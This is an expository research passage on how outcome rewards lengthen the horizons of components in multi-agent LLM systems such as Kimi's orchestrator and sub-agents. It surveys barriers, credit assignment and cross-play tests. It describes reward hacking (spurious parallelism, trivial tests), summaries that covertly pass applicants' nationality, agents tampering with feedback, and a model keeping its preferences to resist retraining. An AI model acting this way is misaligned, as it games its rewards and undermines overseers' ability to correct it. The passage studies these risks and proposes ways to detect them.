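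Applied Compute tested whether the skill carried over to new material. A summariser trained on encyclopedia articles, patents, reports and other documents, but no short stories, did about as well on short stories as one whose training included them. But a frozen reader answered the questions in every test, and the company reports no test with a different reader model. Its main argument for written summaries is that people can audit them, whereas the alternative, stored internal states, works for only one model. Even a summary that people can read may be most useful to the reader model used in training, and another reader, human or model, might not get the same answers from "no vincristine".

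## Orchestrators and sub-agents that share a reward

An agent whose context window is filling up can summarise its work or pass parts of the job to other agents that start with empty windows. One model, the orchestrator, splits the task, gives each sub-agent a brief, and builds the final answer from their reports. The website of Kimi, Moonshot AI's assistant, gives the example of a user who wants the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The orchestrator defines the niches, then starts 100 sub-agents that search one niche each.

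A sub-agent's job ends when it sends its report, so its horizon is nominally short, although in some of Kimi's tests a sub-agent could take up to 100 steps. As with the note-taker, the rewards used to train it determine whether its incentives extend past that point.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works and calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run sub-agents in parallel, but as of May 2026 neither company had publicly disclosed whether it trains its models to coordinate.

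### Why Moonshot froze the sub-agents

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), PARL updates only the orchestrator's weights. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints from earlier in training, and PARL treats their reports as observations, like the results of a web search.

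Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. The first is credit assignment, because whether the final answer is right doesn't show which sub-agents worked well. The second is instability, which also affected managers that learned while their workers were changing. To save computation, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and later moved to larger ones, but it trained neither alongside the orchestrator.

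Later versions seem to have kept this design. Zhang reports that K2.6 raised the maximum from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the sub-agents to players, with only the coach learning. Moonshot has since released K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Kimi's *Agent Swarm* directs mobile app users to a K3 version and still gives PARL as the training method.

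Freezing the sub-agents may not completely isolate them from the orchestrator's training. In Moonshot's tests, the orchestrator and the sub-agents were both based on K2.5. If the sub-agents ran on the finished weights, they also had the changes from the orchestrator's training. Similarly, a feature that a language model learns for one token position can appear at others.

### Rewards for splitting the work

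An orchestrator trained only on the final result tends to stop delegating and do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The options in the option-critic shrank to single moves in a similar way. Moonshot's remedy is to add two temporary rewards:

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The performance term scores the final answer. The parallel term rewards starting sub-agents, and the finish term rewards the share of subtasks they complete. Without the finish term, an orchestrator could earn the parallel reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, a form of reward hacking that Moonshot calls spurious parallelism.

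An invented example shows what each term does. Suppose the orchestrator is still poor at dividing tasks early in training, so it answers best when it works alone. The last three columns give the total reward with both weights at 0, with only λ₁ at 0.2, and with both at 0.2.

| Strategy | Performance | Parallel | Finish | No extra rewards | Parallel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
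| Start many sub-agents without a real split | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Split the task properly | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

With no extra rewards, training favours working alone. Adding only the parallel reward makes it favour the fake split, and it favours the real split only when both rewards are added. With practice, the real split's performance might rise to 0.75, and training would then favour it without the extra rewards.

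Moonshot gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that the orchestrator ends up optimising only for the result. This matters because an orchestrator can raise the finish reward by handing out trivial subtasks, just as the test writer in the *MONA* experiments could make its programs pass by writing trivial tests.

Moonshot also limits the length of a run, measured in what it calls critical steps. In each stage, it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. Dividing the same 62 sub-agent steps into 20, 21 and 21 reduces the count to 22, but adding a fourth sub-agent that repeats another's work doesn't reduce it.

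The swarm did better than a single K2.5 agent on all three of Moonshot's tests: two sets of web-research questions (BrowseComp and WideSearch) and an internal test.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, most of the swarm's 17.8-point gain may come from fresh context windows, because a single agent that discarded its old history when its context filled up scored 74.9, 3.5 points below the swarm. The division of labour may account for only those 3.5 points. Moonshot's published comparisons don't include a swarm whose sub-agents trained along with the orchestrator, so the effect of freezing the sub-agents can't be determined from them.

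*SwarmBench* (2026) compared K2.5 with other models as orchestrators. K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. K2.5 might run so many because it was rewarded in training for starting sub-agents. But Qwen3.5, another open model, also ran an unusually large number at once, so PARL may not be the cause.

### One result, several agents

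Other developers train the members of a team together. *s³* (2026) describes teams of four small Qwen3 agents trained by cooperative reinforcement learning and compares them with agents trained alone. In its exploration task, each update uses either 128 teams of four or 512 single agents to keep the comparison fair.

The simplest way to train a team is to give every member the same reward. Suppose three sub-agents search for conferences on some subject, and the team scores a point for each different conference in the final list. Sub-agent 1 finds four, and sub-agents 2 and 3 both find the same two others, so the team scores 6. If the team usually scores 5, training reinforces everything all three did, including the duplicated search. Zhang calls this credit diffusion.

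The difference reward, a standard idea from research on teams of learning agents, compares the team's result with what it would have been without one member:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without i)

G is the team's score. "Without i" can mean leaving out the sub-agent's report or replacing its action with some other one.

| Sub-agent | Shared reward | Team score without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
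| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Sub-agent 1 now gets all the credit, and sub-agents 2 and 3 get none. This is partly fair, because removing either one alone would not have lowered the team's score. However, removing both would have lowered it by two points, and the orchestrator may be at fault for sending them to search the same place. Another method, the Shapley value, averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could have joined the team. Sub-agent 2 adds two conferences if it joins before sub-agent 3 and none if it joins after. The same is true of sub-agent 3, so each gets a credit of 1, and the three credits add up to the team's 6. Zhang's survey includes one method that assigns credit to language-model agents in this way.

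G(all without i) doesn't depend on what sub-agent i did, so any change in i's behaviour that raises the difference reward Dᵢ raises the team's score by the same amount. On average, training on Dᵢ therefore pushes sub-agent i in the same direction as training on the team's score. The difference reward only removes noise, like the baseline that practitioners subtract from the return in ordinary policy-gradient training.

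Computing it exactly means working out one more result for every member of the team. COMA, a method from classical multi-agent reinforcement learning, avoids this by training a critic, a second model that estimates the team's return Q for any combination of actions. The credit for sub-agent i is

Q(actions taken) − average of Q over the actions i might have taken

The average weights each alternative by the agent's current probability of choosing it and holds the other agents' simultaneous actions fixed. If the note-taker writes notes A and B equally often, and the critic estimates their returns as 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.7. Note B gets a credit of +0.2 and note A gets −0.2. Because the critic estimates the whole return, the credit includes later effects.

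### Counterfactual credit for messages and plans

COMA's average is easy to compute when an agent has five possible moves, but a language model's message can be almost any text. This may be one reason few groups have tried anything similar for single messages. In Zhang's pool, 23 works attach their training signal to a whole agent, 10 to a role, 8 to the orchestrator, 5 to a turn and 2 to a message. The rest have no such signal. Only C3 explicitly estimates how the result would have changed if a particular message had been different. M-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to hierarchical teams, works at a coarser level. The survey includes Puppeteer, which trains a controller over frozen sub-agents, mainly for its work on rewards and orchestration. Zhang chose the pool by hand and warns that the counts don't measure the whole field.

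Since then, the clearest examples of counterfactual credit have concerned the orchestrator's plans. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, train an orchestrator to write a plan that lists the agents to start. For each agent, it gives a duty, a level of model capability, and the other agents whose output it should read. The reward is for a correct answer, with a bonus for using few tokens and a penalty for complicated teams. Ordinary GRPO would apply the same credit to every token in the plan. Chen and colleagues add these steps:

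1. Run the team that the plan describes and record the reward.
2. Change one item in the plan, by deleting a connection between agents, replacing a specific duty with a generic one, or moving an agent to the next weaker model.
3. Run the changed team and subtract its reward from the original.
4. Raise the probability of whichever version of that item did better, in proportion to the size of the difference up to a limit. Ignore very small differences.

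For example, a plan might assign a strong model to check some arithmetic and receive a reward of 1.10. If a weaker model gets the same answer using fewer resources, the reward might rise to 1.16. Training then makes the weaker model more likely to be chosen for that position, and this part of the update doesn't change the rest of the plan. If the weaker model misses an error and the reward drops to 0.10, training strongly favours the original choice.

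*COLLATOR* had the best average of the orchestration methods Chen and colleagues tested on six question sets, and a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than the others. Most of the questions are school mathematics problems that a good model can solve alone, so they are a weak test of dividing up long work.

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses branching runs on longer tasks, including deep research. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks, sends them to sub-agents, and uses the results to choose the next goal. As in PARL, the sub-agents stay frozen. To judge one decision, the training program restarts a finished run from that point with its history intact, has the orchestrator decide again, and runs the task to the end. Comparing these branches shows how the decision affected the result and the cost.

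A decision's performance reward is the probability, given the outcomes of the runs that followed it, that its true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of attempts. A decision with no successes always earns 0.5. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, but two successes in four attempts earn 0.92, even though only half of them succeeded. The reward therefore measures the evidence that a decision can work at all more than how reliably it works.

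Liu and colleagues' method beat the strongest competing method by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks. The trained orchestrator also worked with sub-agents that were not used in training. This is encouraging, because it might have learned to give instructions that only its training sub-agents interpret correctly. The result is weaker evidence about hidden influence, since the frozen loan reader also responded to tone without any special training.

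Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. As of 4 May 2026, the survey had found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. *E³-ORCH*, which came out in September, still trains it only implicitly, because its branches start from goals and plans. The gap matters for safety as well as cost, since this decision determines how long the whole system keeps acting.

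### Whether cleaner credit wears away short-sightedness

*COLLATOR* and *E³-ORCH* assign credit to an orchestrator, which already has a long horizon. If developers did the same for sub-agents, each one would learn more clearly how its report affects the final result. A sub-agent that could raise the team's score by doing its job slightly worse would then discover this sooner than under a crude shared reward.

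Suppose that in the note-taker example, several sub-agents each write a note about their own part of a task, and the team's reward is the number of parts answered correctly. As before, note A succeeds 50% of the time and note B 90%. One sub-agent writes either A or B, and all the others write A. The table shows roughly how many runs with each note are needed for B's 0.4 advantage to be twice the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.

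| Sub-agents in the team | Runs with each note, shared reward | Runs with each note, difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 46 | 9 |
| 10 | 121 | 9 |
| 100 | 1,246 | 9 |

Under the shared reward, the luck of the other sub-agents hides the effect of one note. The difference reward removes that luck, so the number of runs needed to reveal the incentive doesn't depend on the size of the team. With 100 sub-agents, training on the shared reward takes about 140 times as many runs as training on the difference reward.

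This supports the argument about speed, with two qualifications. The first is that the difference reward takes extra compute, because a team of ten needs ten extra results for every run. If each result took as much compute as a full run, most of the advantage would disappear, since training would need one-fourteenth as many runs but 11 times as much compute for each. Usually, though, leaving out one report means regenerating only the final answer, which takes much less compute, and a critic like COMA's needs no extra runs.

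The second is that a shared reward doesn't keep sub-agents short-sighted for long. The exploration teams in *s³* trained on 128 runs per update for 200 updates. If a sub-agent in such a team wrote each note half the time, about 92 runs would reveal the advantage of B, which is less than one update. Even in a team of 100, about 20 updates of that size would be enough. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which adds noise, but a crude reward still only delays the loss of a short horizon. The delay is longest for behaviour that the sub-agent rarely tries. In a team of ten, revealing the advantage of a note that appears once in a hundred runs would take about 46 updates under the shared reward, compared with two or three under the difference reward.

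No experiment seems to have tested this directly by training the same team with each reward and checking at intervals how much the sub-agents' local quality falls. The nearest evidence comes from the loan task, where both the frozen reader's approval and ordinary training on the whole run led to hidden use of nationality, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't compare how quickly each did so.

Developers have other good reasons to credit each sub-agent for its own contribution. This avoids rewarding sub-agents that duplicate work or do nothing, and it should require less training. The learned local rewards in *Optimas* already assign credit this way, so a developer can adopt the method without ever deciding to lengthen a component's horizon.

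Freezing the sub-agents' weights avoids the problem there, but it also stops the sub-agents from learning anything new. The orchestrator can still learn which instructions produce high-scoring reports, whatever the reason for the scores. If a sub-agent writes more confidently when the brief calls it an expert, and the grader gives confident answers higher scores, training will favour that brief.

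Designers could also assign credit using a comparison that leaves out some of the later effects. Suppose a search sub-agent reports to a checker. If the report admits doubts, the checker repeats the search and the team's reward averages 0.7. If the report sounds certain, the checker approves it without repeating the search, and a lenient grader gives the team 0.8. A method that reruns everything after the report would credit the confident tone with 0.1. Another method could change the report but replay the checker's recorded approval. If the tone affects the score only through the checker, the score would then be 0.8 in both cases and the tone would get no credit.

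This resembles the path-specific objective of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, with the checker as the delicate part. The drawback is that a report would also earn nothing for helping the checker find a real mistake. Chen et al. and Liu et al. instead let the later agents respond to each change, since they want to measure its full effect on the final reward.

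## What the cases share and where they differ

The learners in the ten cases range from one adjustable weight to about a trillion, and the components pass each other anything from lists of numbers to plain English. In these experiments, though, information about the final result reached early components by only six routes.

| Route | Example | Barrier that closes it | What stays open | What the barrier cost |
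|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the interface | A language model whose token positions are trained together; robot and driving systems | A stop-gradient | Later rewards in the component's return | From a small gain for a robot arm to a simulated car completing 60% of its route instead of 70% |
| Shared return | A test writer and a loan summarizer trained on the final result | Leaving later rewards out of the early step's return | Tricks that fit inside one step, and influence over whoever approves the step | Loan decisions fell from almost all correct to 70% correct, as the designers wanted |
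| Shared weights | Token positions again; orchestrators and sub-agents that share a reward | Separate weights, or a separate adapter, for each component | Any reward that depends on the result | About a million extra weights per step in one workflow |
| Local reward computed from outcomes | Judging an early step by running the later ones | Approval that the overseer gives before anyone knows the result | Mistakes the judge makes every time, and forecasts that count a hack as success | Good steps that the judge doesn't understand earn too little |
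| Selection among variants | Myopic learners selected by an outer loop | Context swapping, or choosing versions by their local scores | Drifting environments, which defeat swapping, and developers' informal choices | Slower learning in some runs of the simulated news site |
| Written feedback | Language-model pipelines tuned on one final metric | Feedback that covers only the component's own input and output | Selection, if the tool still keeps whichever prompts raise the final score | Nobody seems to have measured it |

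The shared return is the most common feature of these cases. It was also applied to the options in hierarchical reinforcement learning, the chess analyses in the work on supervising reasoning by step or by final answer, and the summaries that agents write for their own later use.

Developers can weaken the final reward's influence on a component without removing it. Li and colleagues reduce the credit for each summary according to how many tokens the agent wrote afterwards, so the final reward has less effect on the training of early summaries than late ones. Their larger coding agent solved 66.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with this correction and 63.0% without it. If a note-taker also had a local score, reducing the outcome's weight below 0.25 would make training favor note A again.

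### The note-taker behind each barrier

As before, note A scores 0.9 locally and leads to a right answer 50% of the time, while note B scores 0.8 and leads to a right answer 90% of the time. Suppose that only one route is open at a time, and that the outcome has a weight of 1 wherever it counts.

| The only open route | Without the barrier | With the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (if notes were lists of numbers) | The answerer's errors push the note-taker towards B | Only the local score trains it, which favours A |
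| Shared return | A totals 1.4 and B totals 1.7, so B wins | 0.9 against 0.8, so A wins |
| Shared weights | The answerer's training changes the notes in ways nobody chose | Only the local score trains the note-taker, which favours A |
| Local reward from a frozen answerer | 1.4 against 1.7, so B wins | An overseer who forecasts 50% for both notes gives 1.4 against 1.3, so A wins |
| Selection among eight note-takers | The one that writes B a fifth of the time has the best system, at 58% against 50% | Its local score is 0.88 against 0.90, so it comes last |
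| Written feedback | A critic reads the wrong answer, and the new prompt asks for something like B | The critic sees only the note and its local score, so the prompt asks for A |

Each barrier leads to note A here only because the other five routes are closed. If the outcome stays in the note-taker's return, a stop-gradient leaves the totals at 1.4 and 1.7. Real systems often have several routes open. GEPA, for example, uses both written feedback and selection, so a developer who censored the feedback would still select for note B.

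Closing every route lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, which is a real loss only if note B's advantage was legitimate. In that case, the developers can recover the accuracy once they understand why B does better. If B works by repeating figures that the answerer tends to misread, adding a bonus of more than 0.1 to the local score for repeating them makes B the higher-scoring note without any outcome training.

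In these experiments, barriers did the least harm where a useful training signal replaced the blocked one. The stop-gradient hurt the simulated car's performance less when the backbone had action tokens to learn from. Li and colleagues' smaller agent did much worse on command-line tasks when its summaries were no longer trained on the final reward and no other signal replaced it.

In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter summariser with a reward that depends only on the past. The training program hides about half of an agent's old history. A frozen model reads the summary and the visible half, then tries to reconstruct the hidden parts. A judge model scores how much it recovered and how much it invented. The reward is that score minus a small penalty for length.

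Coding agents solved 59% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with SumOne's summaries, 63% with their full history, and 57% with a summariser trained on its reader's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues then trained the coding agent by reinforcement learning, after which it solved 68% with SumOne's summaries and 65% with its own. On search questions, the scores were 0.55 with SumOne's summaries and 0.57 with the agent's own. This is about the closest comparison available between a summariser trained only on the past and an outcome-trained agent that writes its own summaries, and it suggests that the barrier can leave performance almost unchanged.

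Such a reward wouldn't suit every summariser. In the loan task, a model rebuilding the application would need the applicant's nationality, so the reward would encourage the summariser to state it.

### Testing whether a component is still short-sighted

Closing the routes makes the training myopic, but the component may still behave non-myopically. The most direct test is to give it a choice in which present score and later gain conflict, as Krueger and colleagues did with a game in which an agent plays against its past self. To test a note-taker this way, developers would need documents for which they already know one note that scores better now and another that brings more gain later. They seldom know this in advance, so they need tests that can reveal an influence nobody predicted.

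**Changing one fact.** Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationality on each loan application and left everything else alone. The same procedure works for any fact that an early component is supposed to leave out:

1. Run the whole system on a set of inputs and record the final decisions.
2. Run it again on the same inputs, to find out how often decisions change by chance.
3. Change the one fact, run it a third time, and count the changes.

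If 4% of 200 decisions change on the plain rerun and 30% change after the swap, the fact accounts for about 26 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5. In the loan task, the decision-maker saw only the summary, so any effect had to pass through the summary. If the later component also sees the original document, developers should change the fact only in the copy that the early component reads.

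The test's weakness is that somebody has to guess the right fact. It would have found nothing wrong with the test writer, which conveyed no forbidden information.

Retraining with the link cut requires no guesswork. Developers train the system once with the link intact and once with it cut, then compare both the final result and the component's own local score. They need the local score to distinguish non-myopic behaviour from the component doing its job well.

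| With the link open | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better final result, worse local score | The component gives up present score for later gain | A note-taker that switches from A to B |
| Better final result, equal or better local score | What helps later also helps now | Coding agents whose summaries became more faithful |
| No difference in either | The link adds little, or training never found a use for it | Agents in the *MONA* auctions, which never learned to take turns |

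The comparison isolates the effect of cutting the gradient only if nothing else changes, and the FeUdal Networks comparison changed two things at once. Equal results can also mislead, which is why Wu and colleagues measured the local myopia bonus as well as the myopia gap. The test requires a second training run, which is expensive for a large model.

### Partners the component never trained with

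Two components that train together can also develop habits that work only with each other. Developers can check for this by pairing one of them with a partner from a different training run, a test called cross-play. Most of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about the colours and numbers of their cards, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. A perfect score is 25.

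Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of several methods, varying the network design and random seed, and had every pair play 10,000 games. With SAD, a strong joint-training method, agents scored an average of 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents they had not trained with. For instance, one agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but an unfamiliar partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

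Colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so nothing in the rules makes one such convention better than another, and each training run settles on its own. A simpler game has the same problem. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together will agree on one of the nine and score 1, but two such agents from different pairs match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever, they score 0.9 even if they have never trained together.

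Other-Play trains agents to make that choice. In each training game, the program relabels the interchangeable parts at random for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A convention that depends on a particular colour then fails, and the agents have to find one that works despite the relabelling.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that a much simpler change does even better. Reinforcement learning often includes a small bonus for keeping choices random, to encourage exploration. They made this bonus five times larger, then had the trained agents always take their most probable action.

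| Two-player Hanabi agents | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Ordinary joint training, small randomness bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Ordinary joint training, larger randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

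The scores with training partners are nearly identical, so a developer who tested only the complete team would have no reason to choose one row over another. The gap is wider in bigger teams. With the small bonus, four-player agents averaged 24.59 with their own team and 0.31 with strangers.

The remedies have limits. Other-Play requires someone to know which parts of the task are interchangeable, and its agents could still agree that a hint about any colour means one particular move. The larger randomness bonus failed in another game, Yokai, where the gap closed only once the agents were too random to learn the game.

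Hu and colleagues also had twenty members of a board-game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading jointly trained agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the jointly trained one. The Other-Play agent had also learned to predict playable cards, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference.

Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners can also reveal that one of them does too little. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated kitchen where two cooks share the reward for putting onions in a pot, but each receives a small penalty for moving. Ordinary joint training always ended with one cook doing the work while the other avoided moving. Such a team scores well, but two idle cooks paired together do not. Their method trains each agent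 against an imagined partner that does as much damage as it can without straying too far from the real one, which made idling a poor strategy for both cooks. Sub-agents that share one team reward could also leave the work to others.

Qu and colleagues also tested pairs of small language models that debate school mathematics problems. In all six pairings of separately trained models, their method raised the share of problems that both models got right by 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points over ordinary joint training. These results don't show how much worse language models do with unfamiliar partners than with their training partners.

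Some results suggest that sharing a language helps agents cooperate. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, described the game to their agent in words instead of a string of bits. It learned only by playing with itself, yet cooperated with separately trained copies and with agents built by other methods. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed teams of two commercial language models scored between what each model scored with copies of itself. That result is preliminary, and because it comes from pairing different models, it is weak evidence about models that have spent months training on a joint reward.

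One study suggests that an answerer from a second training run is a reasonable substitute for a real stranger to the note-taker, such as an answerer built by another company. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested Other-Play in the game Yokai, using 11 versions of the training code that differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights. Strangers from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and strangers from different versions averaged 4.85. The study covered only one method in one game.

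Suppose the note-taker's system is right 90% of the time with its own answerer. If accuracy is still 88% with a new answerer, note B probably contains information that any reader can use. If it drops to 55%, the two components have developed a code that other answerers can't read. But a high score with a new answerer doesn't prove that the help is legitimate. Early in training, the loan summaries swayed even an untrained copy of Gemini, so this kind of cross-play test would not have flagged them.

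Few of the ten cases test a component with partners it wasn't trained with. SumOne's summariser did well with four new coding agents. They solved 3 to 8 points more tasks with its summaries than with their own, but 4 to 8 points fewer than with their full history. The summariser was trained without any agent, so it had little chance to develop conventions that only one agent could use.

The coding agents that Li and colleagues trained on the final reward show signs of such habits. Training raised the larger agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by 6.6 points when it worked from its own summaries, but by only 2.3 points when it could read up to 160,000 tokens of uncut history. The untrained model scored about the same both ways, so the longer total history that summaries allow doesn't explain the difference. The agent had apparently learned to work from summaries like its own. Giving those summaries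 to a different agent would show whether training had adapted the summaries as well.

### Long horizons that no barrier removes

All of these barriers act on training signals that come from later results. A component can acquire a long horizon in other ways.

Imitation is the most familiar case. People plan ahead, so a model that learns to predict what they write or do learns some of their planning, as the shirt-folding robot would. A language model can write as a business leader would, including about long-term strategy. If a pipeline calls such a model for one short step and the input prompts that kind of thinking, the model may plan beyond that step.

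Most general-purpose models have also already been trained by reinforcement learning with a reward at the end of each run, and a stop-gradient or a local reward in the new pipeline does not undo that training. Developers may even ask for a long horizon, for example by making next year's profit a goal in an agent's instructions.

Training on approval can also introduce a long-term goal if the overseer judges actions by their distant effects. A model trained on a programmer's guesses of how many users each new feature will attract may learn to aim for more users, even though nobody measured the actual numbers.

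Other arguments are more speculative. In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, training might favour the goal without a time limit because it is shorter to specify. A model that cared only about today might still arrange a payment for tomorrow if someone offered it coins now in return.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed a stranger possibility, in which training lengthens a model's horizon because that raises its immediate reward. For example, an AI might want to collect only blue stamps while its daily reward counts stamps of every colour. If it cares only about today, it passes up red stamps and scores badly. If it also cares about the future, it has a reason to collect every colour for now, so that training doesn't change its preference for blue. Training may therefore favour the long-sighted version, which gets more reward each day. Training could also just correct the preference,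 so the argument depends on the longer horizon being the easier change to make.

Two of the tests would miss most of these causes. Retraining with the link cut produces two models that imitate the same people and share the same history, so comparing them shows no difference. Cross-play may not help either, since ordinary human foresight works well with strangers. A test that puts present score in conflict with later gain still works, because it doesn't depend on where the long horizon came from.

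### Resistance to correction

The experiments in the ten cases recorded accuracy, reward and sometimes the quality of intermediate outputs. None seems to have measured whether a component resists retraining or shutdown, although this is a large part of the safety case for short horizons.

A few cases came close. Agents blocked the camera in the gridworld and tampered with their feedback in the room with the apples, but both actions raised their score in the same episode. The gridworld agent that started out always hacking was easy to correct, though it had no way to affect its own training.

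A system may prepare for later steps without resisting correction. A transformer that stores a sine for later use does so out of habit, which gives it no reason to resist retraining. Researchers disagree about how often training produces such habits and how often it produces planners. Some expect that copying the best performers yields agents that repeat what worked before, while others expect planners to outcompete them because planners adapt faster when conditions change.

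A direct test would take fairly little work. Developers could let a note-taker flag its own notes as faulty, tell it in its prompt that they will use flagged notes to retrain it, and ensure that a flag changes neither the answer nor any score. They could then plant the same faults in the notes of two note-takers, one trained on outcomes and one trained only on its local score. If the outcome-trained one recognised the faults just as well but flagged them less often, the score couldn't explain the difference, and its developers would have a reason to suspect that it was protecting something beyond its own step.
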